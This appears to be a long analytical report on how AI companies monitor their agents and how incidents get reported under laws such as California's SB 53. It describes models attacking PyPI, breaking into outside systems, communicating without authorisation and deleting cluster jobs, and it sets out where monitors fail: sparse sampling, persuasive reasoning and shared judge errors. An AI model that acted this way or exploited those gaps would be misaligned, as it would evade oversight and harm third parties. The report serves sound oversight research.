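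On the most natural reading, an unreviewed flag isn't a discovery. If every flag from the hypothetical monitor counted as one, the company would have to file roughly 10,000 false reports along with 90 true ones. Most of California's definitions also depend on facts that can't be found in a transcript. A monitor may detect that a model sent its own weights to a stranger, but not whether anyone was later harmed.

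Deception is the difficult case because it can occur entirely within the records that a monitor reads. Someone still has to decide whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a suspicion score from 1 to 10 doesn't determine that.

New York's "reasonable belief" standard is easier to meet, since a belief can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. In the invented example, the chance that a flag was real rose from 0.9% to 45% after a second check and to 74% after human review. Few people would call a 0.9% chance grounds for belief, and most would probably accept 74%. The 45% case is harder to judge, and a company can reach it when two models agree, without any human involvement.

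Shutting down an agent because of a flag suggests that the company took the flag seriously, but it doesn't prove that the company knew an incident had occurred. A precaution can make sense even when the odds of an incident are quite low. Anthropic halted its evaluations in July before confirming any incident, and a rule that treated such caution as proof of knowledge would be a bad one.

A company may also have the information without the right people understanding it. In a September letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026) points to OpenAI's own report on its breach. One of OpenAI's internal teams noticed the models' unauthorised communication as early as late May, but the people who could act on it never learned its significance. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. If this had been a reportable incident in California and the team's observation had counted as discovery, the 15-day deadline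 would have passed around mid-June. If discovery required someone to understand what the communication meant, the 15 days might not have begun until July.

Both readings create problems. Counting from the first observation penalises a company for signals that look important only in hindsight, while counting from the moment of understanding favours a company that reviews its flags slowly or assigns no one to review them.

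The second danger has a precedent in data-breach law. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite research on US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell 13.1%. An exemption for "unconfirmed" AI incidents could work similarly, because the company controls whether an incident is ever confirmed.

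US bank examiners deal with this by expecting a prompt review of automated alerts. SB 53 sets no time limit for reviewing a flag, but a large developer must comply with its own published framework, so a promise there to review serious flags within a day would have some force. Casar asked Anthropic for its rules on when staff must escalate an incident, and asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In practice, those rules and responsibilities would largely determine when the company could be said to know about an incident.

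### Report now or check first?

The argument for early notice is strongest when a delay could be disastrous. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify escalation before harm occurs: the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. The paper's main precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

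July's breach illustrates the last condition. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. If both companies had sent early notices to the same authority, that authority might have made the connection sooner.

But the smallpox rule doesn't support sending out flags that no one has checked. It removes the need to wait for an outbreak, but someone must still establish that a patient has smallpox. Likewise, Gomez and colleagues would escalate a theft of model weights before anyone had used them to cause harm, but a monitor could still be wrong about whether a theft took place. A legislature could drop the requirement for harm and still require some human verification.

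Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold for reporting is too low, reports of doubtful value can swamp the system, which is one reason to wait. Another is that first accounts contain mistakes, such as Anthropic's withdrawn claim about what Claude believed. SB 53 offers some protection to a developer that reports early and gets something wrong. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, though a cautious legal department might still prefer to wait.

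Staged reporting is meant to satisfy both sides. Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents shortly after discovery and add details and the results of their investigation later, citing Article 73 of the AI Act as an example. SB 53 also lets developers amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require them to, so an early error could stay on file unless the office asks about it.

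A recipient also can tell little from a report's stage about how much checking has been done. A monitor might send an "initial" report ten minutes after its first flag, or a team might send one after two weeks of studying the evidence. The recipient needs to know which, particularly if it has to decide overnight whether to shut something down.

### What researchers propose

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US fields, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides. They reduced the design of a reporting system to seven choices:

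- its policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- the type of incident
- how far the risk has materialised
- whether reporting is mandatory
- whether reporters are anonymous
- what happens after a report arrives

The possible reporters in the framework are people and organisations. Its seven choices don't include how reporters learned of the incident or how accurate their past reports were.

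In their framework, Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant to hold companies accountable. They find that few systems manage both, because people are reluctant to volunteer information that may lead to a fine. Their leading example of a learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally can't use reports made to the system for enforcement. A similar channel could accept AI incidents that a company suspects but hasn't confirmed.

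Copying the aviation system may be difficult, since a railway version attracted only 23 of 800 companies. Scale is another problem, which Wei and Heim don't discuss. The aviation system has received over 2 million reports since 1975, whereas the first pass of one Anthropic search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A voluntary channel for raw flags would need heavy filtering before anyone could learn from it.

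Gomez and colleagues focus on which incidents deserve international attention. They arrange eight criteria in a flowchart, starting with whether AI was a cause and whether the incident falls within scope. Three dangers then trigger immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. The later criteria are a shared root cause with other incidents, severe harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

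The researchers applied the flowchart to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One discarded case was an allegation that OpenAI had not alerted authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. It was discarded because AI was a possible means of detecting the harm rather than a cause of it. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently.

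Their first step does record confidence, but only about whether AI caused the incident. None of the 27 candidate criteria they chose from was the reliability of the source. The closest was the delay before detection, which they excluded as a property of the monitoring system and not of the incident. That is reasonable when classifying an event that everyone accepts took place. But someone who receives a new flag must first decide whether there was an event at all, and the properties of the monitoring system matter a great deal to that decision.

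Gomez and colleagues also object that current laws treat each incident separately. They cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would meet a legal threshold, and the incident has no start date. They propose that developers measure such harms continuously and report when the rate rises abnormally above a baseline.

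This would suit automated monitors, because a rate can be informative even if many individual flags are wrong. But the baseline is valid only while the monitor stays the same. If a company installs a more sensitive model, the measured rate may jump with no change in users' health.

Of the three papers, Sidhu and colleagues' comes closest to requiring a track record. They recommend that companies set and document how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, then count both. Companies would also recalibrate their monitors on a schedule, perhaps monthly or quarterly, and after major changes such as a model update. A company can count a miss only if it comes to light some other way, such as through a report from a person. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

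They also offer a template for initial and follow-up reports, which separates what was observed from what was inferred better than SB 53's four items do. One box is for observable behaviour, without causal explanations, and another is for suspected causes. Reporters can mark dates, numbers of people affected and economic damage as known, estimated or unknown, but they can't mark the incident itself as uncertain. The form requires a first name and surname, so a person would have to sign for a monitor's report, but it has no field for whether that person checked it. It also has no field for counts of false alarms and misses, so a company that knows exactly how often its monitor is wrong could follow every guideline and still leave this out of its report.

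## What do AI monitors report today, and who reads it?

Incident reporting laws and forms require very little information about monitors, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published a fair amount about theirs. Most flags go to small groups of the companies' own staff. OpenAI also alerts outside developers when it flags their agents, and it has designed a system that will alert its own staff without showing them the flagged conversation.

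### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its employees' coding agents that ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's strongest models. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and written reasoning. By OpenAI's count it covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest comes from custom or local setups. The more severe cases go to a person within 30 minutes. That may be soon enough to contain a slow mistake but too late to stop an agent from deleting a directory, which can take a second.

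In its first five months, the monitor sent roughly 1,000 conversations, all of moderate severity, to members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams for review. According to IT Brief UK, many came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke misbehaviour to see how the system responds, so well under 1,000 incidents must have arisen in ordinary work. Nobody can calculate the monitor's precision without knowing how many of the conversations were false alarms.

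No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden plan of its own. How reassuring this is depends on what share of scheming cases the monitor catches. If it catches 90%, even two real cases would almost certainly have produced a flag. If it catches only 10%, there could have been 28 real cases and still a 5% chance of no flags (0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that misses are independent. They probably aren't, because a monitor that overlooks one kind of scheming will tend to overlook it every time, so the absence of flags is even weaker evidence that no scheming occurred.

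OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and had found further incidents that might otherwise have escaped notice. Employees can only report what they notice, so this doesn't show that the monitor's recall is 100%.

Suppose there were 100 real incidents, 40 obvious and 60 subtle. The monitor catches all 40 obvious ones and 12 of the subtle ones. Employees report ten incidents, all obvious. The claim that the monitor flagged everything employees reported would be true, even though the monitor missed 48 incidents and had a mediocre recall of 52%.

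Employee reports are a weak test of a monitor, although a monitor that failed this test would have a serious flaw. The red-team cases are a better test, because the staff who planted them know how many there were and can make some subtle.

### Anthropic's two monitors and the filter behind them

Anthropic reads a smaller share of its internal traffic and filters the flags much more heavily. Its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers February to July, describes two monitors that work after the fact. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, while the other also reads the prompt, which usually contains the earlier steps of the run. The sampling rates below come from a security blog's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

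| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with written reasoning, from common agent software | Replies only (Claude Opus 4.6) | All |
| Other replies with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Replies only (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from common coding agents | Prompts and replies (Claude Opus 4.8) | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and replies (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.2% |
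| All other traffic | Prompts and replies (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads whatever the first one flags. According to the document, the monitors look for serious violations of what the user wanted, deception, sabotage, weakened security, and attempts by an agent to make itself harder to observe.

Sampling 25% of calls reaches a much larger share of agent runs. A run may contain dozens of tool calls, and with only ten eligible calls, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Because a late prompt includes the earlier steps, one sample from late in a run can show most of it. At a 0.2% sampling rate, a run with 100 calls has only an 18% chance of being sampled at all. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all took place in traffic sampled at that rate.

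A second stage then filters out common kinds of false alarm. The most detailed figures are in a risk update that Anthropic published in April, when both monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. The second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts and replies.

Anthropic tested that stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day of real traffic, and four got through. With only five transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Anthropic also wrote that it regularly changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall. It did not run a similar test for the other monitor's second stage.

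By August the filter had become stricter, or Anthropic had measured it differently. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by thezvi that quotes the original, gives the reduction in false positives as a factor of about 185. In two cases the filter also lost most of the true positives. If it keeps 40% of the true flags, for example, the odds that a surviving flag is real are 74 times higher than before (0.4 × 185), but more than half of the incidents that the first stage caught are lost. This greatly helps the researcher reading the surviving flags, but anyone using them to count incidents will get a large undercount.

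A summarising tool then condenses what remains, in layers, and shows the most worrying actions to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems. They read about 50 agent runs a week. They can open the full run, so they do see the original evidence, but which runs they open depends largely on a model's summaries.

OpenAI's 1,000 conversations in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the other company's rate. This may be a coincidence. But if reviewers' available time sets the number at both companies, an outsider could learn from a steady 50 a week how much people can read and very little about how often agents misbehave.

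According to the April update, the researchers then report strange behaviour on Anthropic's internal Slack, a workplace chat service, and staff weigh various factors to decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Major problems are more likely to get a well-staffed team, while rare failures with no clear path to a serious incident are less likely to get attention. Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations work. The escalation report, in the terms used here, is an informal chat message, and its author decides how much to say about the monitor.

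The same update describes two occasions when Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither reached the researchers, probably because the second stage prioritizes the most dangerous scenarios on Anthropic's list. A comparison with employee reports can expose this kind of failure, so OpenAI's claim to have passed one does have some value.

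In another case, no monitor was running. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. According to ai.rud.is, people found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but it can't confirm this without a record, which better judgment by a monitor would not have supplied. Coverage also depends on safeguards being switched on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse.

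Google DeepMind has built a comparable prototype. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that the prototype has reviewed a million coding-agent tasks and passes its findings to people. It sorts every flag under a list of threats adapted from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Most flagged events happened because agents had misread an instruction or been too eager to finish the job, not because of hostile intent. The company gave the same account in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

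This can mislead the reader of a flag, because the category comes from a catalogue of deliberate attacks and so suggests a motive that is usually absent. Shah and Flynn name coverage, recall and time to response as measures of the system's performance. They don't include precision, though someone who has just received a flag would probably want to know it first.

### Searching 481 million old transcripts

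Anthropic's search for its cybersecurity incidents was a different sort of monitoring, because Anthropic went back through old records looking only for that kind of incident. Its July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs but missed the fourth incident.

Anthropic later said it had used an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August only because they were gathering material for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. The missed set included a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the attack had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

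The search never reached the January transcript, so the miss doesn't show whether the agents would have judged it correctly. A reader in July had no way to see that the search had left this transcript out. The figure of 141,006 runs counted only those that Anthropic had identified and searched, though it looks like the size of the whole problem. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

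Anthropic's second search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), as well as transcripts from training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of agents that other agents had started.

The first stage was a simple check for traces of internet access, so a large language model didn't have to read every transcript closely. It kept only 1.9% of the transcripts, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The four incidents consisted of seven separate runs, so only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that passed the first stage belonged to a known incident. That precision would be far too low for alerts sent to people, but it is acceptable in a first stage meant to avoid discarding anything important. The second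 stage then has to exclude nearly all the harmless transcripts. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand of them, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read.

Anthropic's conclusion that there were no other cases of similar or worse severity is much better supported than its July count, but its method could still have missed some. The first stage would have dropped any incident that left no trace of internet access. Claude then had to recognize the incidents that remained, and a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it. The conclusion also doesn't rule out less severe incidents.

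A search like this also can't prevent anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It has also added a classifier (a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, in that order.

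A researcher reading one of the 50 weekly runs has to decide whether to act, while the person who gets an alert from the new classifier learns that action has already been taken and mostly has to decide whether it was a mistake. False alarms therefore interrupt evaluations as well as take up reviewers' time. Such interruptions are easier to accept in a test environment than in a customer's business.

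### Alerts to outside developers

Many companies build products on OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI monitors some of these customers' agents for actions the user may not have intended, and can stop a conversation, interrupting the customer's work. Customers can also ask to receive alerts.

The first message goes to a server that the customer runs and contains little more than an alert ID, which the server then uses to fetch the details. OpenAI's *Get project safety alert* defines the fields.

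| Field | What it contains | What it gives the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| `id`, `created_at` | The alert's ID and the time of its creation | A way to refer to the alert |
| `error_type` | "Potentially unintended" data transfer, data access or destructive activity, or "other" | The kind of problem to look for |
| `model` | A model's name, presumably the agent's | Which agent to examine |
| `reason` | A description derived from the category, or nothing | No more than the category does |
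| `request_id`, `response_id` | IDs of the flagged request and response | The place in its own records to start |
| `request_paused` | Whether OpenAI registered a block | A hint that the agent may have stopped |

The `reason` field adds almost no information to `error_type`. OpenAI derives its text from `error_type`, so two alerts in the same category would carry the same kind of generic description whether the agent had deleted one temporary file or a whole database. The field is empty for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to keep.

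The alert therefore contains an inference that the agent may have done something unintended, but almost none of the observation behind it. It has no field for the monitor's confidence, the severity of the problem or the share of past alerts that proved right. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag shows that someone should review the agent's actions, but "does not establish that the user violated a policy" or that the agent disobeyed instructions. OpenAI adds that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

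A `request_paused` value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block, but it doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so the flagged action may already be complete. A recipient who sees "true" and takes no further action could be making a serious mistake.

The two IDs make the alert usable because they lead to the customer's records of what the agent was asked to do and what it did. OpenAI advises customers to preserve those records, stop the agent from taking further actions, and have the responsible user or operator compare its work with the intended task. Suppose an alert for "potentially unintended destructive activity" leads to records showing that the agent deleted 300 files. If the operator had asked the agent to clear old backups, and the 300 files were old backups, the alert is a false alarm. The operator can check this in two minutes,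 without having to infer the intended task as the monitor did.

A brief alert to someone who already knows the context can work better than a detailed one to a stranger. The reader of a suspicious activity report, by contrast, has only the narrative. This depends on the customer having kept good records and on someone looking at the alert. Alerts go first to a server, and a person may never see them unless somebody has programmed the server to notify one. OpenAI lets the organisation set up a central feed of alerts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through its administrators' console.

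OpenAI may also check the alert before sending it. In its list of automatic messages, OpenAI says it sends this one when an "approved" safety alert is available. A recipient can't tell from that word whether a person or a second program approved it.

A lack of alerts is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't cover every kind of API request with this monitor. A customer who has received no alerts would first need to find out whether its agents are being monitored at all. OpenAI also warns that the alerts are not a complete audit history. Customers who want to know how reliable the alerts are would have to keep their own record of which alerts proved right and which problems they discovered some other way.

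### Signals without the content

With developer alerts, the recipient can see the evidence. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing puts OpenAI itself in the position of a recipient who can't.

The system is for API customers with "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after it has processed a request. A hospital or a bank might insist on this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. The existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction by itself, so they may miss an attacker whose individual requests all look innocent.

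Anthropic introduced a 30-day data retention period for business customers who want its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's argument, as ai.rud.is relates it, is that the company has seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

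OpenAI's alternative uses automated systems to look for patterns in data that stays on the customer's servers, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer controls. If the systems find a possible risk, OpenAI receives a signal with the type of activity but not the prompts or responses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* reports that this signal can inform enforcement decisions. Customers can investigate in their own systems, and can share details with OpenAI to appeal or to explain legitimate activity. In August, OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and release a technical white paper in September.

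An OpenAI employee might receive a report like "possible malware development, customer 4172" and have to decide whether to restrict that customer's access. The employee can't read the conversation or separate what the monitor observed from what it inferred. To estimate the odds of misuse with Bayes' rule, the employee has only the prior odds for this kind of customer and the signal's likelihood ratio. If OpenAI has measured that ratio well, the signal may justify a phone call or even a temporary restriction, but otherwise the employee can't tell how much weight to give it.

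The customer can supply the missing information and will often want to. A hospital whose key has been stolen has good reason to look through its logs and tell OpenAI what it finds. A security firm can show that its client gave it permission to test the network. These are good checks because the customer has records that the monitor did not have, such as contracts and login times.

They work much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. Only the customer can then read the evidence, and the customer can choose what to share. OpenAI could treat a refusal to share as a bad sign, but a bank with strict confidentiality rules might also refuse, so a refusal alone doesn't show misuse.

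OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review them, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases to the authorities.

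## How reliable are AI monitors, and what misleads them?

AI companies publish more about how much traffic their monitors check than about how often the flags are right. Most error rates come from researchers who tested monitors on records with known answers. These rates vary greatly between models, and several experiments show how a monitor can get the basis of a report wrong as well as its verdict.

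### Misses and false alarms

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 of them proprietary and 10 open-source. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of records. Both records in a pair respond to the same task, one with misbehaviour and one without, so a monitor can't do well by flagging every task that sounds dangerous. The 3,010 records fall into three categories:

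- safety and permission violations (1,172 records), such as insecure code or help with a harmful request
- sycophancy and bias (962), where a hint in the prompt draws the model into a wrong answer
- specification gaming (876), where the model exploits a loophole in a task instead of doing what the task intends

The researchers tried to exclude honest mistakes. They kept a case of sycophancy only if the same model answered correctly without the hint, and they counted a response as gaming only if two reviewers agreed.

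Individual monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). The researchers gave more detailed figures for four models under two kinds of instruction, one that asked only for a verdict and one that also asked the monitor to quote its evidence. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the miss and false-alarm rates.

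| Monitor | Verdict only: missed | Verdict only: false alarms | Likelihood ratio | With quotes: missed | With quotes: false alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 2.0 | 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 2.0 | 13% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 2.4 | 7% | 58% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 1.8 | 20% | 36% | 2.2 |

A flag from one of these monitors roughly doubles the odds that a record contains misbehaviour. This helps somewhat when half the records are bad, as in the benchmark, but is almost no help when only one in 100,000 is bad.

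Ordinary traffic should be easier to judge, because most of it looks nothing like an incident. Anthropic's internal monitors flagged about 1% of what they read, so their false-positive rate on that traffic can't have been much higher than 1%. The benchmark is a better guide to the second check in a monitoring system, which is given only records that already look suspicious.

Asking monitors for quotes reduced misses for all four models, but for three of them it increased false alarms by more than it reduced misses. For those three, a flag with quotes was weaker evidence than one without. Yang and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads monitors to read too much into text that is easy to quote. A recipient would probably still trust the report with quotes more. Quotes are useful because the recipient can check them against the transcript, but a monitor can quote accurately and still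 reach the wrong judgment.

A monitor's overall error rate can also hide large differences between kinds of incident. With the verdict-only instruction, GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of safety violations but only 18% of specification gaming cases. DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety violations and 33% of sycophancy cases.

Specialized training widened such gaps. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on examples of insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code rose to 86%. An operator who tested this monitor only on insecure code would have thought it nearly perfect.

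More capable models make better monitors. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had several OpenAI models look for misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations and rate its severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of human experts than o3's, and o3's were closer than o1's. The models ranked in the same order on a combined measure of precision and recall. OpenAI had released o1 only about a year earlier, so these figures probably understate what a monitor built on a late-2026 model can do.

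The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

Misses also affect any count based on flags. AISI built a monitor to detect models cheating in its tests, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples people had identified by hand. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. That is reasonable if nearly all the flags are correct, but if many are false, the true number of cases could be lower than the count.

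### Sorting incidents that people have already recorded

Language models also classify incidents after the fact, which is easier in some ways because a person has already written a description. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports. To decide whether each entry matched a precise question, the model judged separately whether the entry involved the right people or systems and whether it involved the right kind of harm.

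The researchers compared its answers with those of human raters on two questions. Three people rated entries on injuries involving autonomous vehicles, and four rated entries on AI chatbots. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives averages over pairs of raters.

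| Decision | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: does the whole entry match? | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Vehicles: right subject? | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles: right kind of harm? | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: does the whole entry match? | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Chatbots: right subject? | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Chatbots: right kind of harm? | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On the overall decision, the model agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with one another. Mengesha and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check because each average comes from at most six pairs of raters. They also suspect that one rater agreed perfectly with the model because the rater had seen its labels. For vehicles, people agreed far more with each other about the kind of harm than they did with the model, which the overall figure does not show.

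Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy. When human raters reach a kappa of only 0.56, some entries may have no clear right answer, and adding more raters can't show that a model is right about those.

In one case from the same study, reasonable matches produced a misleading number. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, the model found two matching entries from 2024, which together covered two instances of harm. It found 12 from 2025 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase, and neither described an individual event. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about an assessment of harmful chatbot personas.

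Anyone who saw only the totals would have concluded that harm had risen at least five-thousandfold. The researchers read the entries and then used usage figures to estimate a rise of about 1.7 times.

### When the monitor believes the model it is watching

A monitor that reads a transcript often sees the watched model's explanation of its actions alongside the evidence of what it did. Anthropic measured the effect of these explanations by running an offline monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8 with a second-stage filter, over the three incidents it had disclosed in July.

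In the worst incident, the PyPI attack by Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed it. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

The 1% flag rate for this incident is about the same as the rate at which an earlier version of Anthropic's monitoring flagged ordinary internal traffic. The two figures come from different versions and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a flag was about as likely on ordinary traffic as on this incident (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it was little evidence of a problem.

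Monitors should sometimes read a model's reasoning. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into a stranger's system, and the monitor flagged it, probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, so it would probably have missed the break-in without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning may also cause false alarms, because a legitimate security exercise may look like an attack without the model's explanation. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for harmless runs with the reasoning removed.

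AISI found a similar effect in a simulated security exercise, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame. GPT-6.2 Astra, monitoring GPT-6 Astra, missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the decline or give the number of records tested, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Exame also cites other experiments in which the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. Giving a monitor more to read can therefore make it better or worse, so operators have to test the effect on their own monitors.

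People can make the monitor's mistake too, as Anthropic did in July when it relied on what Claude had written about being in a simulation. Two experiments in the September analysis show that Claude's statements were weak evidence.

In the first, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly described the system as real for about 1% of actions, described 72% of actions as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

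Second, the researchers edited the evidence in reruns, adding signs of a real environment just before the model committed to uploading its malicious package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. This makes it difficult to argue that the stated belief caused the behaviour.

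Anthropic blamed the original error partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The September analysis also has a weakness, because language models classified most of the outputs and staff could not check them all. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions, as in the rerun experiment, than in absolute rates. A classifier that is consistently too strict will distort both sides of a comparison similarly.

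The September post also contained ordinary factual errors. Anthropic first wrote that the package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. It later corrected these claims to less than an hour and one system. Readers can easily absorb such corrections, since a wrong duration doesn't change the explanation of why the model acted.

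### Mistakes that models share

Checking one monitor's judgment against several others' helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because language models tend to be wrong about the same things.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the first implies the second. It compared the models' answers with labels from 100 people for each question. The nine models together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and their majority vote was not meaningfully better than the best single model.

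*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same problem among ten open-weight models that judged which of two responses was better. Even when all ten agreed, they provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated votes implies an average correlation of about 0.2. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only as much evidence as about five independent ones.

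Ignoring the correlation makes weak results look solid. The researchers repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges' preference was statistically significant. It was significant in 79% of the sets when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

Using different models reduces shared errors somewhat. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But neither a new model family nor a new prompt removed the shared errors.

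Companies may also have reasons to want their models monitored only by models from the same family. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's systems. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and has warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

Neither of the two papers on judges tested monitors of AI agents, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Monitors can also fail together because they read the same misleading text, as the Mythos 5 incident suggests. A second monitor that reads different evidence may therefore be more useful than a second model that reads the same transcript.

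### Reasons and summaries

An escalation report usually gives a reason for the flag. If a language model wrote that reason, it may not be what actually caused the flag.

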